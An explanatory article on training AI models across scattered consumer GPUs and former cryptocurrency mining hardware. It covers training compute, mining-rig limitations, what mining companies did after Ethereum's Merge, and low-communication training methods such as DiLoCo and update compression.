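# Training AI on pooled consumer graphics cards and former mining hardware

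## What does it mean to train AI on scattered or second-hand graphics cards?

A graphics card, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. AI companies train their largest models on tens of thousands of costly GPUs in data centres. Many millions of cheaper ones are in gaming PCs, in small clusters at universities and firms, and in racks once used to mine cryptocurrency. Since about 2020, researchers and start-ups have been training AI models on these scattered machines, usually by linking them over the ordinary internet. Their models are still small compared with those of the big companies. The work interests people who want control over AI to spread more widely, and it worries people who doubt that governments can monitor a training run that takes place in many locations.

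### Why games, mining and AI use the same chip

Engineers designed the GPU for games. To draw a frame, a computer must work out the colour of several million pixels. One pixel's colour hardly depends on its neighbour's, so thousands of small processing units can do the work at the same time. Neural networks also need many calculations done at once. A network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned, are stored in large tables. Running the network mostly means multiplying those tables with others, which breaks down into a huge number of small multiplications and additions.

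Cryptocurrency mining is a guessing contest. Ethereum was for years the most important coin for owners of graphics cards. Its miners raced to find a value that only brute-force calculation can produce, according to the documentation of Geth, a program for taking part in the Ethereum network. The winner could add the next block of transactions and collect a reward. A graphics card can try many guesses at once, so miners bought gaming cards in bulk and put several in each mining rig, a cheap computer built to hold them.

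Nvidia, the largest maker of GPUs, sells them in two broad lines. Consumer cards, such as the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090, go into gaming PCs. Data-centre chips, such as the A100 and H100, go into servers. They have more memory and faster links to neighbouring chips, and those links matter a good deal for training.

### What happens in training

To train a model, a computer repeats one short procedure many times. It takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and runs the model over it to predict each next token (the forward pass). It then compares the predictions with the real text and works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass). This gives the gradient, a list of corrections with one entry per parameter. The computer adjusts every parameter slightly according to its correction (the update) and fetches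 the next batch. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 updates, each from a batch of about 63 million tokens, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI.

Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. It needs only the forward pass, so it takes less memory than training and produces no gradients to share with other machines.

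Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pre-training, traditionally by far the larger phase, the model learns to predict raw data. Post-training then tunes it into something useful. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the scores determine how the model is updated. Generating the attempts is inference, which means running the model, so a machine too weak for pre-training can still contribute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of Apple's M3 Ultra, a desktop platform with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which can run a model as large as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

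### How to measure the work

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Writers often confuse the two, which differ in the same way as litres and litres per minute.

A simple rule gives the total for a language model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that training costs about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass costs about twice as much, and the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for generating code, gives the reason: the computer has to work out one set of gradients for the parameters and another for the inputs to each layer, through which the error travels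 back to the layer before. That adds 4. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The rule ignores attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another and takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, found that attention usually accounted for less than 10% of the total in the models of its day. The rule has stayed reasonably accurate since. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. For mixture-of-experts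 models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts") on any given token, the rule has to be adjusted to count only the parameters in use.

To convert FLOP into training time, we need to know the hardware's speed. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training, but Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically achieves only 20% to 60% of the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. At 40%, training INTELLECT-1 would take one H100 nearly five years. It would take a hundred H100s about two and a half weeks if no time were lost by splitting the work among them. Because real collections of hardware mix many kinds of chip, analysts often measure them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same peak speed as one H100.

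### Why the connection between machines matters

A node is one machine, or a group of tightly linked machines, in a larger network. In data parallelism, each node holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. To keep the copies from drifting apart, the nodes regularly exchange their gradients or parameters and average them. This exchange is called synchronisation, and in the standard method it happens after every batch.

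The gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so it is a large file. Gensyn, a company that builds networks for this kind of training and is keen on the idea, works through a small case in *GPT@home*. A model with 1 billion parameters, at two bytes each, produces 2 gigabytes of gradient per update. Sending it takes at least 16 seconds over a connection with a bandwidth (carrying capacity) of 1 gigabit per second. At 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI takes as a typical home upload speed, the same transfer would last almost four and a half minutes, and the card might sit idle meanwhile.

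Data parallelism also requires the whole model to fit on every node. If it doesn't fit, the nodes can use pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next. The run then depends on every machine in the chain, and any of them may be slow or disconnect.

### Three kinds of reuse

Repurposing mining or gaming hardware for AI can mean three different things, and people often cite evidence about one when arguing about another.

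It may mean reusing mining cards. On 15 September 2022, in an upgrade known as the Merge, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which holders of the coin pledge their holdings as security. Miners lost their best source of income in a day. According to CoinShares's *Beyond Bitcoin*, more than 1.2 petahashes per second of mining power went offline (a petahash is 10¹⁵ guesses at the puzzle miners solve). Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin that ran on a similar puzzle, gained only about 0.2 petahashes per second in the following weeks. Other coins absorbed some cards too, but PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* reported the day after the Merge that miners had quickly found nothing that paid close to what Ethereum had. By then, many cards had halved in price since the start of the year. The practical questions are whether a machine built for mining can do AI work at all, and at what cost.

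Bitcoin mining machines use ASICs rather than GPUs. These chips are made for a single calculation and cannot train a neural network, so a Bitcoin company that moves into AI keeps its site and grid connection but replaces its machines with new data-centre chips. Epoch AI cites cost assumptions from the mining company IREN that indicate how much of the investment can be reused. Mining capacity of one exahash per second (10¹⁸ guesses per second) costs about $30 million. At IREN's listed prices, about $19 million of that is for machines and $11 million is for the site. The converted site is an ordinary data centre with one owner and one location, so it has little to do with scattered hardware. However, estimates of how large a pool of machines could grow sometimes use the whole Bitcoin network, including its ASICs, for comparison.

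Lastly, they may mean pooling machines that stay with their owners, who run a program that connects their hardware to a shared training run, out of enthusiasm or for pay. Pooling raises most of the hard questions: how machines can train together over slow connections, how small cards can handle a big model, how good the results are, how a network can check that a stranger's machine did its work, how much hardware such a network could attract, and what regulators could still see or do about it. Whether the approach beats renting a data centre is a question for both reused and pooled cards, since both start from hardware that somebody has already bought. The categories can overlap, as when a former miner keeps the old rig and connects it to a pool.

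### Many sites or many owners

Kryś and colleagues separate two cases that policy debates often conflate. In multi-site training, one organisation trains a model across several of its own data centres. They call this "distributed training" and give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. The motive is largely electricity. They report that the biggest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and that projections for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which is hard to obtain in one place. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute machines to one training run over the internet, as with INTELLECT-1. These machines need not be gaming PCs, and Epoch AI's description of the practice includes thousands of small data centres as well as individuals.

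Writers use these terms inconsistently. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calls a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen large sites "decentralized", though it would be multi-site training under the distinction above. Computer scientists have long called any training on more than one GPU "distributed", which now includes the training of every large model.

Kryś and colleagues also require that decentralised training have no central coordinator. Taken strictly, this would leave the category empty, because they acknowledge that no training system is yet fully decentralised, and Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1. Ownership is a more useful test. It also determines who can be held responsible for a training run, which is what matters in compute governance, the use of computing hardware to observe or regulate AI development. Such rules often set a compute threshold,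 an amount of training FLOP or a cluster size above which legal duties apply. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 170 times what INTELLECT-1 used.

### From volunteer computing to shared training

Projects were borrowing strangers' computers long before modern AI. SETI@home started in 1999 to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life on volunteers' PCs, Folding@home followed in 2000 with simulations of proteins, and in 2002 BOINC offered a common platform for such projects. They all split their work into pieces that each PC could finish independently. Training a single neural network is harder to split this way, and early projects mostly avoided the problem. Volunteers' machines played practice games for Leela Chess Zero, for instance, while one central server did the training. *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using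 Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020) proposed Learning@home, a design for training one large model across thousands of home PCs. Each PC would hold some of the model's experts, and if it dropped out, the model would continue without them. The tests were small, using four gaming cards with artificial delays, three rented cloud machines in the United States and Europe, and some modest models trained under simulated delays and failures. A year later, *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) presented a system called DeDLOC and used it to train a Bengali language model with real volunteers. Forty people contributed time on 91 devices, and the model was ready in eight days, 1.8 times as fast as a comparison run on eight V100 data-centre chips. However, the model had just 17 million parameters, and the team added 16 rented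 cloud GPUs of its own. It had also given participants instructions for contributing through free cloud services instead of their own computers.

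## Can a mining rig be turned into an AI machine?

A mining rig can rarely be used as an AI machine without changes. Its graphics cards may be good enough for some AI work, but the rest of the machine lacks most of what training needs, because Ethereum mining didn't need it. The cards also vary a lot. Some mining companies became AI companies after Ethereum stopped paying miners in September 2022, but mostly by buying new chips or leasing out their sites and power.

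### The puzzle that shaped the rig

Ethash, Ethereum's mining algorithm, relied on a large table of scrambled numbers, and every card held a copy in its own memory. The Ethereum Foundation's specification, *ethereum.ethash*, sets the table at about 1 gigabyte for the earliest blocks and adds roughly 8 megabytes every 30,000 blocks. The table had reached about 5.4 gigabytes when mining ended, after some 15.5 million blocks.

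The scrambling comes from hash functions, procedures that turn any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without running them. To make one guess, a card went through these steps:

1. It took a hash of the proposed block, added a trial number called the nonce, and hashed the two together. It then expanded the result into a 128-byte working value, the mix.
2. It calculated a position in the table from the mix.
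3. It read the 128 bytes stored at that position and blended them into the mix.
4. It returned to step 2 until it had done 64 lookups.
5. It compressed the mix, hashed it together with the result of step 1, and compared the final number with a target. A number below the target won the block. Otherwise the card tried another nonce.

The network kept adjusting the target so that blocks arrived at regular intervals, as *Mining algorithms*, a page of Ethereum's own documentation, explains.

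The position of each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, so a card can't fetch the data in advance. The table is also too big to keep inside the processor, which has room for only a few megabytes. Each guess therefore reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes from the card's memory, with very little arithmetic between reads. The most guesses a card can make per second is its memory speed divided by 8,192. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) gives the figures for Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a card made for mining. Its memory delivers 1,493 gigabytes per second, which allows at most 182 million guesses per second. Its listed mining rate is 164 million, so memory speed alone accounts for nearly all of the card's mining performance.

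Ethereum's developers deliberately tied the mining puzzle to memory speed, hoping to keep out purpose-built mining chips and leave mining open to anyone with a gaming PC. A company can design a chip that does one calculation far faster than a graphics card, but it will struggle to give that chip much faster memory.

Ethash needed almost no communication. A card received a 32-byte hash of the block and returned an 8-byte nonce when it won. The table didn't have to be sent, because the card could build it from a seed file of about 85 megabytes. Cards never needed data from each other. Anyone could also check a winning nonce with little computation, by using the seed file to rebuild only the table entries that the nonce had used.

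### What a rig leaves out

Only the graphics cards affect a miner's earnings, so miners have every reason to save on the rest of the machine. A typical rig has six to a dozen cards on an open frame, the cheapest processor that will start the machine, and a few gigabytes of main memory. The cards connect to the rest of the computer through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link for graphics cards. A gaming PC connects its card through sixteen parallel PCIe lanes, while a rig usually uses one lane per card, often through a cheap adapter cable, because one lane is enough to carry a hash and a nonce.

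A single PCIe lane is slow for transferring a gradient. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per entry, the gradient of a model with 7.5 billion parameters is 15 gigabytes. One lane of third-generation PCIe carries about 1 gigabyte per second, so the gradient takes about 15 seconds to leave the card. A sixteen-lane, fourth-generation slot carries about 32 gigabytes per second, so the same transfer takes about half a second. The card then has to receive the averaged gradient.

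How much a 15-second transfer slows training depends on how long the card computes between exchanges. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training this model takes 4.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. A card that sustains 30 trillion FLOP/s would need 15 seconds for a batch of 10,000 tokens, so in the one-lane slot it would spend as long sending the gradient as computing it. In the full-width slot, sending would take about 3% of the combined time. A bigger batch reduces the share of time spent sending, but beyond some size, more data per update stops helping the model.

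The example makes the rig look more capable than it is in one respect. The parameters alone would fill 15 gigabytes, more memory than most mining cards have, and training needs several times that much. The processor and main memory are also a problem. Traffic between cards usually passes through them, and they have to load and prepare the training data, which is demanding work for parts that a miner chose because they were cheap.

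A rig can still be useful despite these limits. A one-lane slot carries one gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second, more than 130 times the home upload speed that Epoch AI assumes in its estimates, so a training method that can cope with home internet connections will have no difficulty with the slot. Inference is easier still if the model fits on a single card, because the model crosses the slot only once, when it loads, and after that only text goes in and out. The owner can also move the cards to a better machine by buying a new motherboard, processor and memory, which leaves only the limits of the cards themselves.

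### A mining card put to AI work

Most miners used ordinary gaming cards, but in 2021 Nvidia began selling the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP) line, which had no display outputs and was supposed to keep gaming cards available for gamers. Xing tested the top model, the CMP 170HX, which sold for about $4,000 to $5,000 that year.

The card's chip has the same core design as the A100, but with 70 processing blocks instead of 108. Its memory is nearly as fast as the A100's, but the card has only 8 gigabytes, while the A100 has 40 or 80. It connects to the computer through four lanes of first-generation PCIe, which together carry about 1 gigabyte per second, no more than the single lane in the example above. Nvidia had also restricted the card's arithmetic.

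The restriction sharply reduces the card's speed in single precision (32-bit numbers). Xing measured 0.39 trillion FLOP/s, about one thirty-second of the theoretical 12.6 trillion. The slowdown comes from one instruction, the fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third in a single step. AI software uses this instruction almost everywhere. A blogger had already found that compiling the software to multiply and add in separate steps avoids the problem. With that change the card reached about 6.2 trillion FLOP/s, more than 15 times its original speed. That is about half the theoretical peak, as expected when each pair of operations takes two steps instead of one.

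Xing then ran a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, on the card in several versions, some of them quantised to save memory by storing each parameter in fewer bits. When the model was reading a prompt, the workaround sped up the quantised versions but not the 32-bit and 16-bit ones. The most heavily compressed version gained the most. Xing reports this gain as more than threefold in the abstract and as 231% in the body of the paper. The two figures agree if 231% is the increase over the original speed.

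Even so, the card read prompts at only 14% to 45% of the speed that an A100's results would predict for a chip of its size. Xing thinks the likely cause is that the software could not use the card's tensor cores, the circuits Nvidia designed for multiplying tables of numbers. The quantised versions did better at writing text, reaching 50% to 78% of the predicted speed. Producing text one token at a time depends mainly on memory speed, as Ethash did, and Nvidia had not restricted the card's memory.

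The results are less encouraging for training than you would expect from the 15-fold figure. Xing did not train any models, and PyTorch, the software most researchers use for training, reached only about 6.3 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. The chip's theoretical speed is about 50 trillion, and two simpler test programs came much closer to it. Xing saw no practical way to fix the slowdown within PyTorch and suggested writing programs for the card by hand, which few people would do for a card with 8 gigabytes of memory.

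The study is also the work of one independent researcher with one card attached to a mini-PC, and it doesn't establish how many such cards exist. Xing started from the $550 million that Nvidia disclosed in mining-card revenue over four quarters, then guessed how sales divided among the five models, using third-party market prices. The resulting estimate is 460,000 to 640,000 cards, of which only 12,000 to 37,000 are the 170HX. Xing considers the totals too low because they leave out earlier mining-only models. Either way, mining-only cards were a small part of what Ethereum's miners owned.

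### Where Ethereum's cards went

Nobody counted the cards when mining ended, but their number can be estimated from the network's total speed. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2023) puts that speed at 874 trillion guesses per second on 7 September 2022, eight days before the end. (CoinShares gives a higher figure, 1,200 trillion, which also exceeds the peak that the Zurich numbers imply for earlier that year.) From the Zurich figure, Ethereum's miners had nearly 15 million cards if the typical one was an RTX 3060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card of the time that makes about 60 million guesses per second. They had almost 30 million if the typical card was an older one making 30 million guesses per second, and about 7 million if it was an RTX 3090 making 120 million.

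Two other figures suggest that 15 million cards is the right order of magnitude. Bloomberg's *AI Needs Specialized Processors. Crypto Miners Say They Have Them* (2023) quotes an estimate from Bitpro Consulting, a broker for miners, that miners had spent $15 billion on the processors. That comes to $1,000 per card, a believable price during the boom. Hashrate Index (2022), which publishes mining data, assumed that the average Ethereum machine used 2.55 joules per million guesses. At that rate the whole fleet drew about 2.2 gigawatts, or roughly 150 watts per card, which is reasonable for a gaming card tuned for mining.

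Other coins could not absorb a fleet of this size. A coin pays out a more or less fixed amount per day, so when more miners join, its puzzle gets harder and each miner earns less. Hashrate Index warned about this just before the Merge. In the Zurich study, Kiffer and colleagues looked for coins whose mining power jumped at the time of the Merge. Because each coin has its own puzzle, they converted mining speeds to their Ethash equivalents, using factors from twelve popular cards and choosing the one that gave the lowest result. They found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power had moved to other coins at the peak. Five coins took nearly all of it, and Ethereum Classic took the most.

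The rush didn't last. Most of the increase had disappeared within days, and by March 2023 the other coins still held an extra 12% or so of Ethereum's former mining power. CoinDesk's *Ex-Ethereum Miners Token Hop to Stay Alive After the Merge* (2022) reported in November that 20% of miners had switched, which fits between the two Zurich figures. Earnings for the same amount of work had fallen to about one eighth of what Ethereum used to pay. Some of those who kept going were betting on higher coin prices, according to forum posts that Kiffer and colleagues read, and others used the heat in their homes or simply believed in mining. (A newer network, Pearl, tries to pay miners for the matrix multiplications that AI uses, so that one calculation could earn twice.)

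So up to 88% of the mining power left these coins within six months, and no data set records what happened to it afterwards. Some owners sold their cards to gamers, some rented them out through online marketplaces, and others presumably switched them off. It would therefore be a mistake to count that mining power as a reserve of AI hardware.

Bitpro estimated that 5% to 15% of mining GPUs could be used for AI and related work such as computer vision, Bloomberg reported in May 2023. For 15 million cards, that is roughly 750,000 to 2.2 million. Bloomberg's article doesn't explain how the percentage was calculated, and Bitpro, a broker that buys and sells such cards, has an interest in the answer. According to the article, the share is small because the suitable cards were mostly expensive ones, which a handful of miners had bought during the boom because nothing cheaper was available.

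The twelve cards in the Zurich study are models that websites recommended for Ethereum mining in 2022, not a sample of what miners owned, but they show what made a good mining card. Half are from AMD, whose cards have long had weaker support in AI software than Nvidia's. Seven have 11 gigabytes of memory or less. That was enough for Ethash, whose table took up 5.4 gigabytes, but in AI the amount of memory determines which models a card can run at all. Only the RTX 3090 and the RTX A5000, a workstation card, combine Nvidia's software with 24 gigabytes of memory.

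A broker who called a card "suitable for AI" in 2023 probably meant that a business customer would pay to rent it. A volunteer network can accept hardware that no customer would rent. For example, an 8-gigabyte card that runs a small model slowly is worth nothing to a cloud company, but it might be useful to a pool that has a way to use it.

### What the mining companies did with theirs

The best-documented fleet belonged to Hive Blockchain, a Canadian company that had bought $66 million worth of Nvidia GPUs in early 2021. Tom's Hardware's 2023 article *Miner Pivots 38,000 GPUs From Crypto to AI* described its plans. Hive had 38,000 GPUs in total, but its AI server project used only 500 of them, just over 1%. The company expected about $1 million a year from the project, or $2,000 per card. According to the article, some of the older cards were of little value for AI, so moving into AI would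 need new investment.

Hive told Bloomberg in 2023 that it hoped to raise its revenue from high-performance computing (renting out powerful machines) to $10 million in 2024 and perhaps twice that by 2025. It got there about a year late, with different hardware. HIVE Digital Technologies (2026), as the company is now called, reported $10.0 million for the fiscal year to March 2025 and $19.5 million for the following one. It attributed the increase to a new cluster of H200 data-centre chips and to strong demand on GPU marketplaces, where owners rent out chips by the hour. By June 2026 it had about 5,500 Nvidia GPUs in its cloud business and planned to double that number by the end of the year. It doesn't say how many of the 5,500 were previously used for mining.

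Hive's latest contracts are all for new chips. One covers 2,016 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs for $350 million over five years, according to The Block's *HIVE reports $79 million quarterly net loss as bitcoin mining revenue falls* (2026). That is nearly $35,000 per chip per year, about 17 times what Hive expected from each of its old cards, though the new chips also cost far more to buy. Hive is still mainly a mining company, with $76 million in revenue from bitcoin mining in the quarter to September 2026 and $8.8 million from AI and other high-performance computing.

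The buildings aren't easy to reuse either. Hive mines in Tier I data centres, which have little backup equipment, and puts its AI chips in Tier III centres, where staff can repair the power supply or cooling without shutting anything down. A power cut may lose a cloud customer a job that has been running for days, whereas a miner loses only the guesses it would have made during the cut.

When people say that miners became AI companies, they usually mean CoreWeave. It started in 2017 as an Ethereum mining business and now rents computing power to AI developers, including OpenAI. CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion for the quarter to September 2026, more than 400 times Hive's revenue from high-performance computing. Its data centres had over 1.7 gigawatts of active power, not far below the 2.2 gigawatts that all of Ethereum's miners together may have used in 2022. But old mining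 cards have no visible part in CoreWeave's AI business. Its announcements are about Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of server hardware, and it funds its growth with debt and customers' prepayments. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) put its debt at nearly $47 billion and its planned capital spending for 2026 at $37 billion or more. CoreWeave is therefore good evidence that a mining company can raise money and build data centres, but very weak evidence for reusing a mining rig.

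Age alone doesn't make a chip worthless for AI, though. CoreWeave said that rental prices for its older chips, of Nvidia's Ampere and Hopper generations, had risen by 30% to 50% in one quarter. Ampere dates from 2020 and includes the A100, the RTX 3090 and the CMP 170HX. A rented A100 comes with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and fast links to other chips, which mining rigs largely lack.

### Why bitcoin's machines are no use for training

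Bitcoin's puzzle doesn't use a table. A miner takes the 80-byte header of a block, runs it twice through a hash function called SHA-256, and compares the result with a target. SHA-256 shifts bits, combines them with simple logic and adds whole numbers, always in the same order, so engineers can build that sequence directly as a circuit and fit many copies of it on one chip. Such a chip, called an ASIC, is so much better than a graphics card at this one job that bitcoin miners stopped using graphics cards more than a decade ago.

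Training consists mostly of multiplication, and SHA-256 contains none, so a bitcoin ASIC has no multipliers. It has nowhere to store a model's parameters, since each mining guess needs only a few dozen bytes of working space. It also can't run a program, so a software update couldn't make it perform a new calculation. The workaround that revived the CMP 170HX was possible because Nvidia had restricted a general-purpose chip, whereas a bitcoin ASIC has no disabled functions to unlock. Because Ethash put ASICs at a disadvantage, Ethereum's miners were left with hardware they could at least try using for something else.

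Bitcoin companies can still offer their sites and grid connections, and the tenant may bring its own GPUs. According to PC Gamer's *Ever-opportunistic bitcoin miners in the US are reportedly now transforming their crypto*, Wired found this pattern across the United States and named nine publicly traded mining companies that planned to move partly or wholly into AI, including Core Scientific, IREN and Riot.

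The sums have since become very large. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin gegen KI* (2026) reports that Riot signed a 15-year lease with an AI company in autumn 2026 for 910 megawatts at its site in Corsicana, Texas. Including earlier contracts, Riot had leased out 1,151 megawatts for about $38 billion. It sold 20,264 bitcoin for around $1.5 billion in the first nine months of the year, mainly to pay for new data centres.

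Hut 8, another Canadian-born miner, has tried both routes. In 2022 it earned $16.9 million from high-performance computing, about 11% of its revenue, and Bloomberg attributed part of that to AI customers. Its chief executive talked then of recovering some value from the company's investment in GPU mining. By November 2026, Hut 8 (2026) had sold its traditional cloud business and was concentrating on power and on data centres for large tenants. Its AI leases were worth an expected $26.6 billion, although it will not hand over the first hall until the second quarter of 2027. Even the buildings are new, and Hut 8 reported finishing the foundations and steel frames of four data halls at one campus. It had also agreed to buy two sites in West Texas from affiliates of Poolin, a bitcoin mining group, for up to $180 million in a bankruptcy sale. It wanted the sites because both already had a live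 grid connection, with room to grow to 230 megawatts.

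## How can machines train together over slow internet connections?

Ordinary data parallelism, with its full exchange of gradients after every batch, breaks down over the internet. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and every node has a connection that carries 100 megabits per second in each direction. At 32 bits per entry the gradient is 40 gigabytes, which takes 3,200 seconds to send. An efficient exchange sends almost this amount twice. Each node first collects and adds up everyone's values for its own share of the parameters, then passes the finished sums to the others. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, give the shortest possible time for such an exchange:

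time = (2 × gradient size ÷ bandwidth) × (1 − 1 ÷ number of nodes) + latency

Latency is the delay before data starts to arrive, usually a fraction of a second. With many nodes, the communication time for a single training step approaches 6,400 seconds, or about an hour and 47 minutes. Communication for a run of 100,000 steps would take 20 years. For DeepSeek-V3, which is 67 times larger, Epoch AI estimates 5,000 years over a home connection.

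Nodes can avoid most of the delay from slow connections by exchanging data less often, sending smaller files, and computing while the data travels. These methods can be combined, and their savings multiply.

### Exchanging every few hundred steps

The oldest method is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic training rule, subtracts from each parameter a small multiple of its gradient. In local SGD, each node applies this rule to its own copy of the model for several steps before the nodes average their copies. Researchers have invented the method several times. Charles and colleagues list four names for it, the earliest from a 1993 paper. The best-known version, federated averaging, dates from 2017 and was designed to train a shared model on phones without personal data leaving the device.

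Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method to language models at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Distributed Low-Communication. One round of training goes like this:

1. Every node starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Node i takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, called inner steps, and arrives at its own version of the parameters, θᵢ.
3. It subtracts the end point from the starting point: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
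4. The M nodes average these differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every node copies the result and starts the next round.

The outer optimiser uses momentum, a running record v of the differences from earlier rounds. With the settings that Douillard and colleagues chose, the update is:

v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

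θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

Momentum carries the model further in directions that persist across rounds, while movements that reverse from one round to the next largely cancel out. Without momentum, and with 1 in place of 0.7, the second line becomes θ − Δ, the average of the nodes' copies, and the procedure is local SGD. With a single inner step of plain SGD per round, it becomes ordinary data parallelism. Nobody has a full theoretical explanation of why the full procedure works so well. Charles and colleagues point out that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function.

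In the main test, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged differences every 500 steps. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism with the same computation reached 15.30, despite communicating 500 times as often. The best result, 14.72, came from one worker making eight times as many updates, which took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saves time and bandwidth but uses computation less efficiently than a single worker making all the updates in sequence.

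The method also tolerated bad connections. When each worker randomly failed to deliver half of its updates, perplexity rose by only 2.1%, even though the workers were training on different kinds of text. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

In the 10-billion-parameter example, exchanging updates every 100 steps spreads the 6,400 seconds out to an average of 64 seconds per step. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a step takes to compute. Charles and colleagues simulated a model of this size on a cluster that finishes a step in 0.8 seconds. To spend even half its time computing, the cluster needs about 105 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism, or 1.4 gigabits per second with DiLoCo at 100 inner steps. Both are well beyond a home connection. Slower hardware needs less bandwidth because it has more time to send each update.

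### Sending a smaller file

Quantisation, which reduces the memory a model needs to run, also shrinks the updates that nodes exchange. Rounding each entry from 32 bits to 8 leaves 256 possible values and cuts the update to a quarter of its size. The exchange in the example then takes 1,600 seconds, or 16 seconds per step when spread over 100 inner steps. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits and 100 inner steps, according to Epoch AI. Four bits would halve the update again. Some researchers have used a single bit, though nobody has yet shown that this works at scale.

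Sparsification leaves out most entries. A node may send a random selection or, more commonly, only the largest entries, which are assumed to matter most. It must also send each entry's position.

Suppose a node divides its update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It rounds each value to 2 bits and uses another 12 bits to give its position in the block. The node therefore sends 14 bits for every 64 entries in the update, instead of 2,048. This nearly 150-fold compression would cut the exchange from 6,400 seconds to about 43, which averages less than half a second per step.

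That figure is optimistic because different nodes will select different entries. The sum of their updates contains every entry that any node selected, so it is larger than each individual file. The nodes could instead download each other's compressed files and add them up locally. With 20 nodes, each would have to download 19 files of about 0.27 gigabytes, which takes about seven minutes at 100 megabits per second.

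Throwing away 63 entries out of 64 would also damage training if the discarded information were lost for good. Error feedback prevents this. The node stores whatever it didn't send, including rounding errors, and adds it to the next update before compressing again:

sent = compress(Δ + stored)

stored ← (Δ + stored) − sent

If an entry is 0.3 in every round and the node sends only values above 1, it sends nothing for three rounds and the accumulated 1.2 in the fourth, so the correction is delayed rather than lost.

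Several methods combine these ideas. DeMo (decoupled momentum), from the start-up Nous Research, sends large updates first and lets small ones accumulate until they are large enough to send. SparseLoCo adds sparsification and quantisation to DiLoCo, and the team training Covenant-72B uses it. Experiments are needed to find out how far such compression can go without harming the model. Epoch AI's projection assumes a more cautious 32-fold compression, with a quarter of the entries sent at 4 bits each. This would bring the exchange in the example to 200 seconds, not counting the time needed to send the entries' positions. Epoch AI notes that many of these techniques remain untested at scale or in combination.

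### Computing while the data travels

DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data the nodes exchange, but all of it still has to cross the network at once while they wait. INTELLECT-1's nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so they spent almost a sixth of the time on communication.

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), Google researchers divide the model's parameters into fragments. The nodes still exchange each fragment once every H steps, but they exchange different fragments at different times, so only a small part of the model is being sent at once. They also keep training during the exchange. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps later, each node merges it with its current version of that fragment. The averaged fragment is slightly out of date by then, but a short delay has little effect on quality.

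If machines keep computing while they exchange updates, an exchange adds no time as long as it finishes before the next one begins. Each of INTELLECT-1's 100 inner steps took about 23 seconds. In the 8-bit example, communication over a 100-megabit connection takes 16 seconds per step, so nodes that compute for 23 seconds per step could exchange updates without pausing. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

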